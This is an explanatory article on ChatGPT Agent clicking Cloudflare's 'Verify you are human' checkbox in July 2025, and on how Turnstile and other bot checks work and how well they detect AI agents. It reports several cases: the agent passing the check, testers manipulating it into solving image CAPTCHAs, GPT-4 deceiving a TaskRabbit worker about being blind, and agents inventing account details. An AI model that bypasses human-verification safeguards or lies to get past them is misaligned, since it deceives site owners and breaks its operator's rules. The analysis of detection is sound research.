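# ChatGPT Agent and Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" checkbox, July 2025

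## What happened, and how did people react?

A CAPTCHA is an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for computer programs. Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep out bots, the programs that open fake accounts by the thousand, post spam or buy up concert tickets. The search engine AltaVista built the first known one in 1997, when spammers were submitting web addresses automatically to push up their rankings. Anyone submitting an address had to retype a word from a distorted picture. Four computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name in 2000, according to notes from Rutgers University. It is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. By 2014 Google's own software could read the distorted letters with 99.8 percent accuracy, and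 that year Google introduced a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot", backed by a risk score that the visitor never saw. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, offers its own checkbox through a system called Turnstile, which tests the visitor's browser.

OpenAI added ChatGPT Agent to its chatbot ChatGPT on 17 July 2025. It was a browser agent, an AI system that reads web pages and decides what to click and type. A subscriber could, for example, ask it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, and it would find a shop's website and work through it (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). It succeeded Operator, which OpenAI had released that January to US subscribers of its most expensive plan. Operator looked at screenshots of web pages and responded with mouse and keyboard actions. ChatGPT Agent kept that ability and added a text-only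 browser, a terminal for running code, and the research skills of another OpenAI product, deep research.

The agent worked in a remote browser on a virtual computer that OpenAI provided, so its visits to websites did not come from the user's own machine. While it worked, the user could watch the browser, read the agent's running commentary on each step, interrupt, or take over the mouse. OpenAI has since retired the product, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now sends users to a successor called ChatGPT Work.

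### The two screenshots

The commentary made the episode famous. A Reddit user called logkn posted two screenshots of it in the forum r/OpenAI. The post went up on a Friday, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. Press coverage took off on Monday 28 July, so that Friday would have been 25 July, eight days after the launch.

Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT agent casually brushes aside ‘I am not a robot’ captcha* gives the fullest description. After putting a link into a form on a web page, the agent wrote that it would click the "Verify you are human" checkbox to get past Cloudflare. "This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot," it added. In a second screenshot, it wrote that "the Cloudflare challenge was successful" and that it would go on to click a button marked Convert. The agent only had to tick the box; the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua pointed out that no picture puzzle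 came up.

The checkbox in the screenshots read "Verify you are human", though many headlines described the agent clicking "I am not a robot". That wording comes from the title of logkn's post, "Agent casually clicking the 'I am not a robot' button", and echoes Google's older checkbox.

It is less clear what the agent was converting. Tom's Hardware noticed that the form asked for a target language for translation, while Futurism described "some sort of link conversion site". A service that translates the content at a given link would fit both descriptions, but logkn gave no background on the task, and neither outlet named the website.

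The evidence is two screenshots from one person, and the many news reports add almost nothing to it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns*, lists 26 articles dated between 28 July and 1 August. The outlets largely relied on each other's reporting. Futurism credited the technology site Ars Technica with spotting the post, as did PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'*. Tom's Hardware credited a German site, WinFuture. None of the three described a test of its own or quoted anyone at Cloudflare. The Independent's *ChatGPT can now pass the ‘I’m not a robot’ test* quoted OpenAI at some length, but only from the launch post, which OpenAI had published before the screenshots existed.

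Shelly Palmer found no verified evidence that the agent had beaten a CAPTCHA and could not reproduce the behaviour, according to the summary in the OECD's entry. The Canadian site SaskToday carried Palmer's column on 29 July. These findings are a reason to doubt the headlines, but only weak evidence against the screenshots, because an agent can pass on one website and fail on the next, and Palmer did not have the address of the site that logkn had used.

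Other users' experiences were also mixed. In two replies to the Reddit post that PC Gamer highlighted, one person said they were promptly banned after asking the agent to set up a server on the chat platform Discord, and another said the agent had refused to do a CAPTCHA at all. Android Authority's hands-on review, *Welcome to dystopia* (2025), has the best-documented case of the agent leaving a check to the user. The reviewer, Calvin Wankhede, asked it to buy pizza ingredients from Walmart. Almost immediately, Walmart's site required the visitor to press and hold a button. The agent recognised this as a check and asked Wankhede to take over. They were past it about ten seconds later, and the agent filled the cart in under four minutes. At the checkout it stopped again and left Wankhede to handle another CAPTCHA, the login and the payment details.

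The closest thing to a later replication is *ChatGPT Agent Violates Policy and Solves Image CAPTCHAs* (2025), in which the security company SPLX reported that its testers had manipulated the agent into solving both simple and image-based CAPTCHAs.

The screenshots are probably genuine. Clicking a box was well within the abilities OpenAI had described, and the agent doing so would explain everything in the pictures. But they show it passing only once, on one unnamed site, which isn't enough to estimate how often it would have succeeded. Users whose agents were stopped by a similar checkbox also had much less reason to post about it.

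### Jokes, alarm and an "AI hazard"

Reddit users first reacted with amusement. ITC.ua quoted one who said that a system trained on human data had every right to identify as human, and that people should respect its choice. In the comments on the Tom's Hardware article, a reader proposed a new CAPTCHA, "Verify that you are a bot". Another wrote that people solving CAPTCHAs had spent years helping to train image-recognition software, and asked what anyone had expected.

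The headlines were darker. The New York Post described the agent passing the check as a "terrifying" step, and the Daily Mail ran its story under "Terrifying app used every day by millions of Americans". The Economic Times asked whether humans were still in charge, and Rosario3, an Argentine outlet, asked whether this was a step towards AI having a mind of its own. PC Gamer was one of the few to put "reportedly" in its headline.

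Several articles cited well-known experts, but at least one remark was older than the event. The Express Tribune's *ChatGPT breaks ‘I am not a robot’ test* (2025) reported a warning from the AI researcher Gary Marcus that such tools could soon outpace the safety nets around them. It also described Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as "echoing" Marcus with the remark that these systems "figure out ways of getting around restrictions we put on them". Hinton had said almost exactly that in a May 2023 CNN report on his departure from Google, carried by the local broadcaster KTVZ. He was expressing a general worry about machines much smarter than people, more than two years before ChatGPT Agent clicked the checkbox.

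The other quotations are harder to trace. *Is AI getting better at being human?*, by Veronica E., attributes to Marcus the line that if these systems "can fool our protections now, imagine what they'll do in five years". It also quotes Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of Agency Enterprise Studio, as saying that a wall had become "just a speed bump", and cites Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led work on AI ethics, as saying that autonomous agents that get past human checkpoints are both powerful and dangerous. The article does not say when or where any of them made these remarks. The remarks may well be accurate, but they are better evidence of how the press framed the story than of whether any expert examined it. The Express Tribune wrote that "multiple developers" had seen the agent get past the checkbox repeatedly, but it did not name any of them.

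The OECD's monitor filed the case as an "AI hazard", its term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. An event that has caused harm is an "AI incident". The hazard label seems fair but does not carry much authority. The entry has a notice that its contents do not represent the official views of the OECD, and its explanations are tagged "AI generated". The explanations are also inconsistent. The monitor lists the same headline from the Indian security site ETCISO on 30 and 31 July, and the case is described as a hazard in the first explanation and an incident in the second.

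### Did the agent break a rule?

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes Operator as "trained to proactively ask the user to take over" for logins, for payment details and "when solving CAPTCHAs". If logkn had been using Operator in January, it would have clearly departed from its training by ticking the box.

The position is less clear for ChatGPT Agent. In its launch post, OpenAI kept the arrangement for logins and promised that the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence", such as a purchase, but did not mention CAPTCHAs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document released the same day, has a chapter on the product's particular risks, covering malicious instructions hidden in web pages, mistakes by the agent, and harmful requests from users. It contains no instruction for CAPTCHAs either. The agent had to seek confirmation before finalising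 actions "that affect the state of the world", with purchases and emails as the examples, and ticking a box on the way to a file conversion is hardly that kind of action. The chapter does forbid users to bypass protective measures, but only those in OpenAI's own services.

Dexerto's *ChatGPT has officially passed the ‘I Am Not a Robot’ captcha test* stated as fact, without giving a source, that the agent was clicking through these checks "despite being instructed not to complete captchas", and called the behaviour unintended. The claim is plausible. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened the controls from Operator, so it is unlikely to have deliberately dropped one, and the agent's behaviour at Walmart is what Operator's training would produce. Dexerto also reported that the agent handed image and text puzzles to the user but ticked simple boxes itself. If that pattern was general, the most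 likely explanation is that the agent kept Operator's habit of handing CAPTCHAs to the user but did not always recognise a lone checkbox as one. That would be a gap in its training rather than defiance. Without the agent's actual instructions, nobody outside OpenAI can be certain that it had been told not to complete CAPTCHAs.

In a 2026 help page, *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT Agent's successor that a task may stop if a website presents a CAPTCHA or blocks automated access.

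### Did it lie?

Much of the coverage assumed that the agent had deceived the check. The Independent reported in its opening line that ChatGPT could "deceive" verification systems, and Futurism wrote that the agent got through by identifying itself as human. There is a case for this view. Someone who sets out to "prove I'm not a bot" is, on the face of it, claiming not to be one, and the agent then ticked a box evidently meant to admit only people.

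The innocent reading fits the words at least as well. The agent was addressing logkn, who had started it and knew it was an AI. An assistant on hold with a bank might similarly tell a colleague, "I have to give her date of birth to prove I'm her," and the colleague would learn what the bank requires without being deceived. On this reading, the agent's sentence was a clumsily phrased but true explanation to the user of why there was an extra step before the conversion.

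Futurism and PC Gamer both tentatively suggested a third possibility, that an AI agent is not strictly a "bot", since programmers often use that word only for software that follows fixed steps. That might justify the sentence about not being a bot, but it doesn't justify ticking a box labelled "Verify you are human".

The bank in the comparison may still end up deceived, and so may the website, but the wording of the box matters. Ticking "I'm not a robot" comes close to signing a first-person statement, whereas "Verify you are human" invites the visitor to undergo a check. The agent started that check by clicking, and Cloudflare's system then made its own assessment. The published commentary doesn't mention any attempt at disguise. The agent can fairly be faulted for going ahead after it had said what the box was for, but that seems closer to walking through a door marked "staff only" than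 to telling a lie.

Even this relies rather heavily on the agent's commentary. The agent generated it for the user, and it is good evidence of the order in which the agent did things but much poorer evidence of any motive it may have had.

The press also had an earlier, clear case of deception to draw on. In a 2023 test, GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, pretended to be blind to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to help it with a CAPTCHA. Veronica E. also recounted this detail. The Daily Beast's *AI Tools Can Now Pass Online ‘Anti-Robot’ Tests* mixed up the two cases and attributed the excuse to ChatGPT Agent, which in logkn's screenshots had told its user exactly which box it was about to click.

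## What does the checkbox test?

The click itself is the least important part of the check, since any program that can control a mouse can tick a box. Cloudflare's blog post *Cloudflare is free of CAPTCHAs; Turnstile is free for everyone* (Wolters, Guerreiro and Martinetti) acknowledges this and adds that bots can even imitate the erratic path of a human hand on a mouse. It says the check depends on "the background data we're analyzing while the box is checked". Most of the data Cloudflare lists concerns the visitor's browser rather than the person using it.

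### Why Cloudflare gave up on puzzles

Cloudflare built Turnstile to replace its own CAPTCHAs, which had frustrated the company. *The end of the road for Cloudflare CAPTCHAs* (Cloudflare, 2022) announced in April 2022 that the company would stop using them and had already cut the number it served by 91 percent. That September, Cloudflare opened Turnstile to every website, including those that were not its customers.

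The main complaint about CAPTCHAs was wasted time. In its press release launching Turnstile, Cloudflare (2022) reported cutting the average challenge from 32 seconds to one second and said it hoped to save internet users 500 years every day. At 32 seconds each, 500 years comes to nearly half a billion puzzles a day, so the 500-year figure looks like an estimate of what the whole internet could save by dropping CAPTCHAs.

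Cloudflare also objected on privacy grounds. In *Announcing Turnstile, a user-friendly, privacy-preserving alternative to CAPTCHA*, Tatoris, Wolters and colleagues complained that small websites had essentially one option, a Google tool with 98 percent of the market, and that using it meant giving data to an advertising company. Cloudflare, which was launching a rival to that tool, acknowledged Google's statement that it does not use this data to target advertising.

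Puzzles also worked poorly. According to Wolters and colleagues, people gave up on about 15 percent of them, and bots solved them more easily than people did. Cloudflare had alternated between CAPTCHAs and Turnstile's own challenges for more than a year, and it concluded that Turnstile worked just as well without asking visitors to do anything. Wolters and colleagues gave no figures from this comparison. Cloudflare then added the checkbox as an extra test for visits that looked suspicious.

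### One visit, step by step

Suppose someone wants to sign up for a newsletter on a site that uses Turnstile. Two of Cloudflare's pages for developers, *Turnstile* and *Validate the token*, set out the sequence:

1. The page loads with a widget, a small panel of Cloudflare's code beside the form. The visitor can already read the page. The widget only stands in the way of submitting the form.
2. Scripts from Cloudflare run in the visitor's browser and set it a series of small tasks.
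3. Cloudflare's system weighs the results and judges whether the visit looks automated.
4. If doubts remain, the widget may show a checkbox. Most visitors never see one.
5. When the check succeeds, Cloudflare issues a token, a string of characters that works as a pass. The browser sends it along with the form.
6. The website's server forwards the token to a Cloudflare service called Siteverify, together with a secret key that belongs to the site. Siteverify confirms or rejects the token, and the server then accepts or refuses the form.

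A token lasts five minutes and should work only once. Siteverify returns a plain success or failure. Some developers move to Turnstile from a Google system that scores each visitor, and Cloudflare warns them in *Turnstile Spin*, a setup guide, that Turnstile has no score. A website therefore can't tell a visitor who passed easily from one who barely passed.

### What the scripts look for

Cloudflare's documentation, last updated in August 2026, lists five kinds of check: proof-of-work, proof-of-space, probing for web APIs, and tests for browser quirks and human behaviour. The same five appear in the 2022 launch post, so they very likely applied when ChatGPT Agent ticked the box in July 2025. Cloudflare does not publish how it carries out each check or how much weight it gives the result. Wolters and colleagues pointed out that bots can fool a challenge more easily once their makers know what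 it looks for. Outsiders have to infer what each check can reveal from how such techniques usually work.

Proof-of-work is a calculation that takes some computing to do but almost none to check. In a typical version, the computer must find a number that, when scrambled together with a given piece of text, produces a result beginning with a run of zeros. The only way to find one is trial and error, and in binary each extra zero doubles the expected number of tries. If the calculation takes a second, a newsletter subscriber would hardly notice, but someone opening a million fake accounts would need more than eleven days of computing. Proof-of-space applies the same idea to memory or storage, which makes it hard to run many browsers on one machine. These checks slow down bulk automation, but they don't test whether a person is present. The computer does the work in either case, so an agent that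 visits one site for one user can complete them as easily as anyone else.

Web APIs are the functions that a browser offers to the pages it displays, such as drawing graphics or reading the size of the screen. A crude bot that only imitates a browser will lack some of them. Browser quirks are small differences in how Chrome, Firefox and Safari handle the same instruction. If a visitor's software identifies itself as Safari but behaves like Chrome, the mismatch is suspicious. Tests like these are good at exposing a fake browser, and Wolters and colleagues described the aim as getting the browser to prove "that it's an actual browser". They are much worse at identifying who or what is operating it. A real browser has the same functions and quirks whether a person, a script or an AI model chooses what to click, although some automation software leaves traces.

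The check for human behaviour sounds closest to the label "Verify you are human", but Cloudflare discloses the least about it. Its lists of signals don't mention the mouse, though PC Gamer made the reasonable guess that Cloudflare's check, like a picture CAPTCHA, looks at how smoothly the mouse moves. Mouse movement would be ambiguous evidence anyway, because a blind visitor with a screen reader may never touch a mouse and a bot can fake a person's uneven movements.

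Cloudflare's system also examines the visitor's connection. Cloudflare's *Turnstile Privacy Addendum*, last updated on 18 June 2025, a month before ChatGPT Agent's launch, lists several connection signals. One is the IP address, which can indicate whether a request comes from a home or a data centre, though people on a company network may also appear to be in a data centre. Another is the TLS fingerprint, the characteristic way a piece of software opens an encrypted connection. A third is the user-agent header, the browser's self-reported name and version, which anyone can change.

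Tatoris and colleagues also mentioned machine-learning models that detect features common among visitors who passed before. Those visitors may not all be human, so if enough well-behaved automation gets through, its features could become part of the pattern the models detect.

### Why the agent saw a box at all

Cloudflare's *Turnstile widgets* describes three types of widget that a website can use. An invisible widget runs the whole check out of sight. A non-interactive widget shows a loading spinner but never asks the visitor to do anything. A managed widget, the type Cloudflare recommends, shows a checkbox only when the system "detects potentially automated traffic".

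The site in logkn's screenshots was therefore probably using a managed widget. Cloudflare also has full-page challenges, which stop visitors before the site loads, but the agent had already entered its link in the form before it got to the checkbox.

If so, Cloudflare's system had already detected something odd about the visit and then accepted the agent anyway, whereas most headlines suggested that it had noticed nothing. We cannot tell how odd the visit looked, because Cloudflare does not publish its threshold for showing the box, and many people see it during ordinary browsing. Cloudflare also does not explain what the click adds to the evidence its scripts have already gathered.

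Turnstile, Cloudflare's checkbox, has no second stage with image puzzles, so the agent did not avoid a harder test by ticking the box. The coverage could easily suggest otherwise. Futurism, for example, called the box a CAPTCHA button, and Google's checkbox can lead to a grid of photographs. Cloudflare's documentation describes the interaction as a box to select, with "no images or text to decipher", and *Widget types*, an older version from before July 2025, has the same phrase. Cloudflare's *Challenges* rules out visual puzzles for its full-page checks too. If the agent had not passed, it would probably have seen an error message or been given the same check again. The image CAPTCHAs in SPLX's test must have come from some other system.

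### What the screenshots leave out

By the time the agent turned to the Convert button, Cloudflare would have issued a token. But a website's server can check the token only after the visitor submits the form, so the screenshots stop just before the site would have accepted or rejected the request.

The site's server may not have checked the token that the widget produces when a visitor passes. If a developer adds the widget to a page but forgets this check, visitors see nothing wrong, because the box still appears and the widget still reports success when they tick it. Cloudflare warns developers that the widget alone does not protect a form, because an attacker can submit made-up text in place of a token. On a site without the check, a far simpler bot than ChatGPT Agent could have used the form without ticking the box.

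Sites seem to skip Turnstile validation fairly often. On 25 September 2026, Cloudflare warned in *Agents can now set up your website's security with Turnstile Spin* that skipping validation leaves sites exposed to bots, and introduced a tool that has an AI coding agent write the missing code. Cloudflare's dashboard also shows a warning when a widget has no matching Siteverify traffic. Cloudflare probably wouldn't have built these features for a rare mistake, but that doesn't mean any particular site is likely to make it.

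The screenshots are good evidence that the agent passed Cloudflare's check in the browser, whether or not the site validated the token. They can't show that the check was protecting anything.

### The word "human"

Turnstile, which shows the "Verify you are human" checkbox, estimates whether a browser session resembles the kinds of automation that websites want to keep out. This is narrower than what website owners would like to know, which is whether the visitor is human. The estimate usually does distinguish people from bots, since most people use ordinary browsers and most unwanted bots work in bulk or in disguise. But it can also flag a person or let a bot through.

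Cloudflare's own language blurs the difference between verifying a person and verifying a device. Turnstile can use Private Access Tokens, a system that Cloudflare developed with Apple, and Tatoris and colleagues wrote that visitors with suitable devices could use it to "prove they're human". Cloudflare actually asks Apple to vouch for the device. A genuine iPhone is decent evidence that a person is nearby, but Apple is vouching only for the phone.

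People also fail the test. During Turnstile's trial period, Wolters and colleagues found that desktop computers at least ten years old often had dead motherboard batteries, which made their clocks wrong. Turnstile checked the clock to catch websites that had mistakenly stored an old copy of the challenge page, so it rejected these computers' owners too. Other people failed because they had changed their browser's user-agent or blocked outside scripts to protect their privacy. Cloudflare's monitoring didn't detect either problem, and the company learned of them only by talking to the people affected.

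That admission is a reason for caution about the same post's claim that Turnstile had blocked more than a million automated sign-ups to Cloudflare in a month "without a reported false positive". A person who can't open an account may well leave without reporting the problem. Cloudflare did add that the revenue from those sign-ups had not changed, which is somewhat reassuring.

Such failures still occur. On 17 November 2026, Cloudflare opened an investigation on its status page, titled *Turnstile verification failures*, after people whose browsers had fingerprinting protection switched on reported trouble. This feature hides or alters details that a website could use to recognise a particular browser, which can make a person look much like a disguised bot to a system that inspects browsers. Some of the reports came from users of the Helium browser. Cubbins (2026), in *Helium browser dev asks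 Cloudflare for help*, attributed the failures to a new Turnstile update.

ChatGPT Agent was the opposite case, because it was not human but was filling in one form for one person who had asked it to. Little about that behavior would trigger most of the checks that Cloudflare describes.

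## Why did the agent get through, and do such checks stop AI agents now?

Turnstile may have failed to recognise ChatGPT Agent as automated. The agent was operating a real browser, and it probably paused irregularly while it worked out each step, which a simple script would not do. Cloudflare may instead have recognised the agent and let it through. By early August 2025, the agent was adding a cryptographic signature to its requests, which lets a website verify that they come from OpenAI. Public records don't show which explanation is right, but the evidence better fits a failure of recognition.

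### Did Turnstile fail to recognise the agent?

In later tests, ChatGPT Agent was fairly easy to tell from a person. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browser agents on a website built for the study, where each agent made 1,000 runs of booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum. ChatGPT Agent used a browser based on Chromium, the open-source core of Google Chrome, but always reported an odd setup of 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Sometimes it reported running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, the shortcut on Windows and Linux.

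It also behaved unlike a person, scrolling in jumps and pasting text into forms instead of typing it. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour alone. It distinguished the agents from 56 student volunteers, and told the agents apart from one another, almost without error.

So the clues were probably there, but Turnstile may not have checked for them in July 2025. In the thread *OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent casually clicks through "I am not a robot" verification* on the forum Hacker News, a commenter called amirhirsch claimed to have written the original detection system for hCaptcha, a competitor of Turnstile. They said the agent would have failed the first test they deployed there, which looked at basic characteristics of mouse movement. This is the opinion of one person, posted under a username, who had been out of the field for six years. logkn's two screenshots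 don't show how the mouse moved.

The opinion is believable, though. In *Guilty until proven human*, Agrawal describes Operator, the agent's predecessor, as moving the mouse in straight lines between targets, without overshooting or correcting itself. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background, still rated Operator as human with high confidence. Agrawal concludes that such systems mostly measure browsers, network addresses and cookies, however their makers describe them. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since he co-founded Roundtable, which sells a detection system based partly on behaviour.

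Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* similarly describes Turnstile as relying mainly on the visitor's device and network. Cloudflare lists human behaviour among Turnstile's checks, so this is a competitor's judgement about how much that check counts. If that judgement is right, an agent in a real browser could pass even if its mouse movements didn't look human.

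The checkbox complicates the explanation because it suggests that Turnstile had noticed something odd. But many scripted bots fail at this point simply because nobody has programmed them to handle the box. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six browser agents and six simpler tools to ten test websites in January and February 2026. When Turnstile presented a challenge, the standard tools for scripting a browser were not equipped to get past it. ChatGPT Agent could read the label and click. It may have looked mildly suspicious to Turnstile but passed because it could click the box and its browser seemed normal enough.

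### Did Cloudflare recognise the agent and let it in?

The first evidence for this explanation is a web request from ChatGPT Agent that the software developer Simon Willison captured. Most of its headers describe an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, but others contain a signature and name chatgpt.com as the sender. The signature's timestamp converts to the evening of 4 August 2025, probably ten days after logkn's post.

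The agent could have been signing its requests from the start. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* dates the announcement of the signing method, Web Bot Auth, to May 2025, two months before OpenAI launched the agent. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* now lists the agent as verified, but there seems to be no public record of whether it was signing its requests on 25 July.

Signing would only have mattered if Turnstile took signatures into account, and no public document seems to settle that either. The best evidence comes from tests by Fayolle and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Agent did send signature headers. It got into a site that used two other Cloudflare defences, one against bots in general and one against AI crawlers. On the site with Turnstile, the check never finished, and the agent was stuck on the verification page. Fayolle and colleagues suspect that something in the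 agent's headers caused this. The agent sometimes then went to their other test sites and clicked buttons there, as if it could get clearance from a less protected site.

So in early 2026, a signature did not guarantee that an agent would get through Turnstile. This is weaker evidence about July 2025, because either company could have changed its system in between. The sample was also small, with 65 visits by ChatGPT Agent, an average of six or seven per site.

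Other documents support this. QA.tech, whose bot tests websites for their owners, tells customers that they cannot switch off a Turnstile widget from Cloudflare's dashboard alone, because firewall rules don't control it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* advises websites to add the signed traffic of the agent's successor to their lists of permitted visitors, so that their defences don't block it. OpenAI would have little reason to give this advice if a signature were enough to get past those defences.

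The checkbox also counts against the idea that Cloudflare knowingly let the agent in. If Cloudflare had already recognized the agent as an approved visitor, it would have had no obvious reason to ask for verification. The signature may have been the deciding factor after the click, but nothing in the public evidence suggests it was.

### How well do the checks detect agents in 2026?

ChatGPT Agent had trouble with Turnstile in early 2026, but the other five agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested each got past it in at least one configuration. All six simpler tools they tested failed.

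Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested Cloudflare's bot detection, which caught only one of their seven agents. Their own classifier caught all seven, though they tested it on a website they had built.

Roundtable compared its own product, Proof of Human, with four competitors, including Turnstile, hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v3. It had an interest in showing that the others miss AI agents, and it chose the tasks and settings. Each system faced 150 bot sessions, split equally among simple scripts, tools that take over a person's browser, and AI agents. The bots had five tasks, such as filling in a survey or writing a product review. Detection rates ranged from 33 percent to 87 percent, with Roundtable's product at the top and Turnstile among the bottom two. A system could have scored 33 percent by catching every simple script and nothing else, so an overall detection rate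 can depend more on the mix of bots than on how well the system detects agents.

The results for reCAPTCHA v3 are harder to reconcile. It did better than Turnstile in Roundtable's benchmark, although Roundtable showed ChatGPT Agent getting past reCAPTCHA v3. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent, Browser Use in its ordinary configurations and even the scripted browsers got past it. Fayolle and colleagues ran their local tests from university addresses, which tend to have good reputations. reCAPTCHA v3 produces a score, and the two teams may also have chosen different thresholds for counting a visitor as a bot.

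### Why the false-alarm rate matters

A detection rate means little by itself because it depends on that choice of threshold. A system that flagged every visitor would detect 100 percent of agents but be useless. To judge reCAPTCHA v3's lead over Turnstile, we would need to know how many real people each system would have flagged at the same settings. Roundtable acknowledged that its benchmark did not measure this.

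False alarms matter more when agents are rare, and hCaptcha wrote that real people's use of browser agents was still minimal in February 2026. If agents made 100 of a website's 10,000 visits, a system that detects 95 percent of agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of people would flag 95 visits by agents and 495 by people, so more than four out of five flagged visits would be human.

This makes Turnstile's poor results look a little better, since Cloudflare may accept letting some well-behaved automation through in order to turn away fewer customers. Without false-alarm figures for each system, nobody can tell whether reCAPTCHA v3 is better at recognising agents or just stricter with everyone.

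Fayolle and colleagues did include people, who passed every defence. But the study had only 40 human visits, an average of four per site, all from two of the researchers' own computers. Even if a check wrongly stopped a third of human visitors, four passes out of four would not be surprising.

Academic classifiers do much better than the commercial systems in published tests. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, distinguished six agents, including ChatGPT, from people and ordinary web crawlers with 100 percent accuracy, using network data and mouse and keyboard behaviour. Fayolle and colleagues reached 99.3 percent without behavioural data, by combining network addresses, connection fingerprints and browser details. They also found that "stealth" modes, meant to hide automation, often made agents easier to detect because the disguises were inconsistent.

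These results show that current agents leave plenty of traces, but not that a website could catch agents this reliably, because the researchers tested each classifier on the same few agents and the same small groups of people they had used to train it. A public website would have visits from agents that weren't in the training data, and from people who use screen readers, old computers and unusual browsers.

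A checkbox that has to decide within a second or two also has very little behaviour to go on. After only three requests to the website, the classifier that Kang and colleagues built had an F1 score, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, of just over 60 percent. Cloudflare seems to be addressing this. Its documentation, updated on 23 October 2026, describes a kind of clearance called Precursor that is "continuously updated based on session behavior", so the assessment can continue after the visitor has got in. That should work better against browser agents than a single check on entry, but there are no independent figures on how well it works.

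### Do puzzles work better?

A checkbox requires almost nothing of an agent, whereas a puzzle requires it to see and reason. In May 2025, two months before the episode, puzzles were still much harder for agents than for people. Luo, Li and colleagues built Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of modern puzzles that agents had to solve from screenshots by clicking, dragging and typing. Each run covered every type of puzzle once. People scored 93.3 percent, while the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, scored 40.0 percent. Agents failed because they overthought the puzzles, divided the pictures into too many parts or misunderstood the controls.

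Even that gap offered less protection on websites that allowed retries. If each attempt is independent, a bot that succeeds 40 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of getting through within five attempts, which is about the same as a person's chance on the first attempt.

Those scores are out of date because the models behind browser agents have improved enormously, but puzzles still stop some very capable systems. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) relays an account of a transcript that Anthropic published in a report on security incidents. One of Anthropic's most powerful Claude models, to which the company restricts access, had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. It kept going over the same images and doubting its conclusions until the challenge expired. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) covers the same finding. A single transcript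 doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a time limit can stop a model that might have found the answer eventually.

Fayolle and colleagues tested AI agents on a CAPTCHA from the company Prosopo, with mixed results. ChatGPT Agent and the open-source agent OpenClaw solved it, as did Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, when it ran on the Sonnet 4.5 model. Browser Use sometimes found the right thing to click but failed to click it. Skyvern reloaded the page endlessly or tried to open an account with Prosopo using invented details.

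Claude for Chrome also refused 20 times to attempt the puzzle, citing rules against getting around checks for humans. Fayolle and colleagues counted these refusals as blocked visits. Roundtable likewise noted that many agents would not attempt hCaptcha's challenges, although most could easily solve them when they tried. Puzzles therefore look effective partly because AI companies' policies stop some agents from attempting them. Those policies don't protect a website from someone who uses a model without such restrictions, and SPLX's testers had already persuaded ChatGPT Agent to solve image CAPTCHAs in 2025.

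### Does it still help to raise the cost?

Defenders of CAPTCHAs can reply that the tests never had to be unbeatable. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the original premise as economic, with tasks that are easy for people but expensive to automate, so that anyone opening accounts at machine speed has to pay. A spammer who can beat the test may still give up if beating it costs more than the spam brings in. Most of the benchmarks above can't be used to assess this defence because they record whether a visit succeeded but not what it cost.

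Paying to have CAPTCHAs solved was cheap long before browser agents arrived. In the Hacker News thread, one commenter linked to a service that charges from $0.50 per 1,000 images, and another said that it had once relied entirely on human labour in poor countries. At that rate, the puzzles for a million fake accounts would cost $500. An agent would have to solve each one for less than a twentieth of a cent to be cheaper. The self-described hCaptcha engineer said that a detection system could push the price up by recognising when the same person was solving one CAPTCHA after another and quietly rejecting their work.

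Browser agents probably matter more for reducing the other work involved in abuse. Without an agent, someone has to write a script for each website and repair it when the page or its defences change. An agent can read the new page and carry on. For now, agents are expensive to run because every step needs a large AI model and a full browser. Fayolle and colleagues think this limits large-scale use to well-funded operators, but they expect the gap to narrow.

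Making abuse expensive should therefore still deter some kinds of abuse, but not others. Abuse that earns a fraction of a cent per account is easy to make unprofitable, even if agents become very cheap. A ticket tout who expects to make $100 on a concert seat will hardly notice the cost of an agent, and raising that cost enough to deter the tout would mean making ordinary fans solve puzzles for far longer than they would tolerate. Websites can also use restrictions that better AI doesn't weaken, such as a limit on purchases per payment card.

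## How can a website tell a permitted agent from an unwanted bot?

Websites need to know who is behind a visit and whether they want what that visitor is doing. A test that perfectly separated humans from bots would let in people whom spammers pay to solve CAPTCHAs, though most websites want to keep them out. It would also block an agent filling a customer's grocery cart, though the shop may want the order. So far, AI companies and security firms have made the most progress on the narrower problem of identifying the company that runs an agent.

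### How an agent signs its requests

Every request for a web page carries headers, short lines of information such as the user-agent. Anyone can change these, so any bot could claim to be ChatGPT. Web Bot Auth adds a signature that only the real operator can produce. The operator makes it with a private key, and the website checks it with a mathematically linked public key, which can't make signatures.

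1. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. Whenever the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs parts of the request with the private key and puts the signature in the headers.
3. The website, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches the request.
4. The website applies its own rules, and may still turn the agent away.

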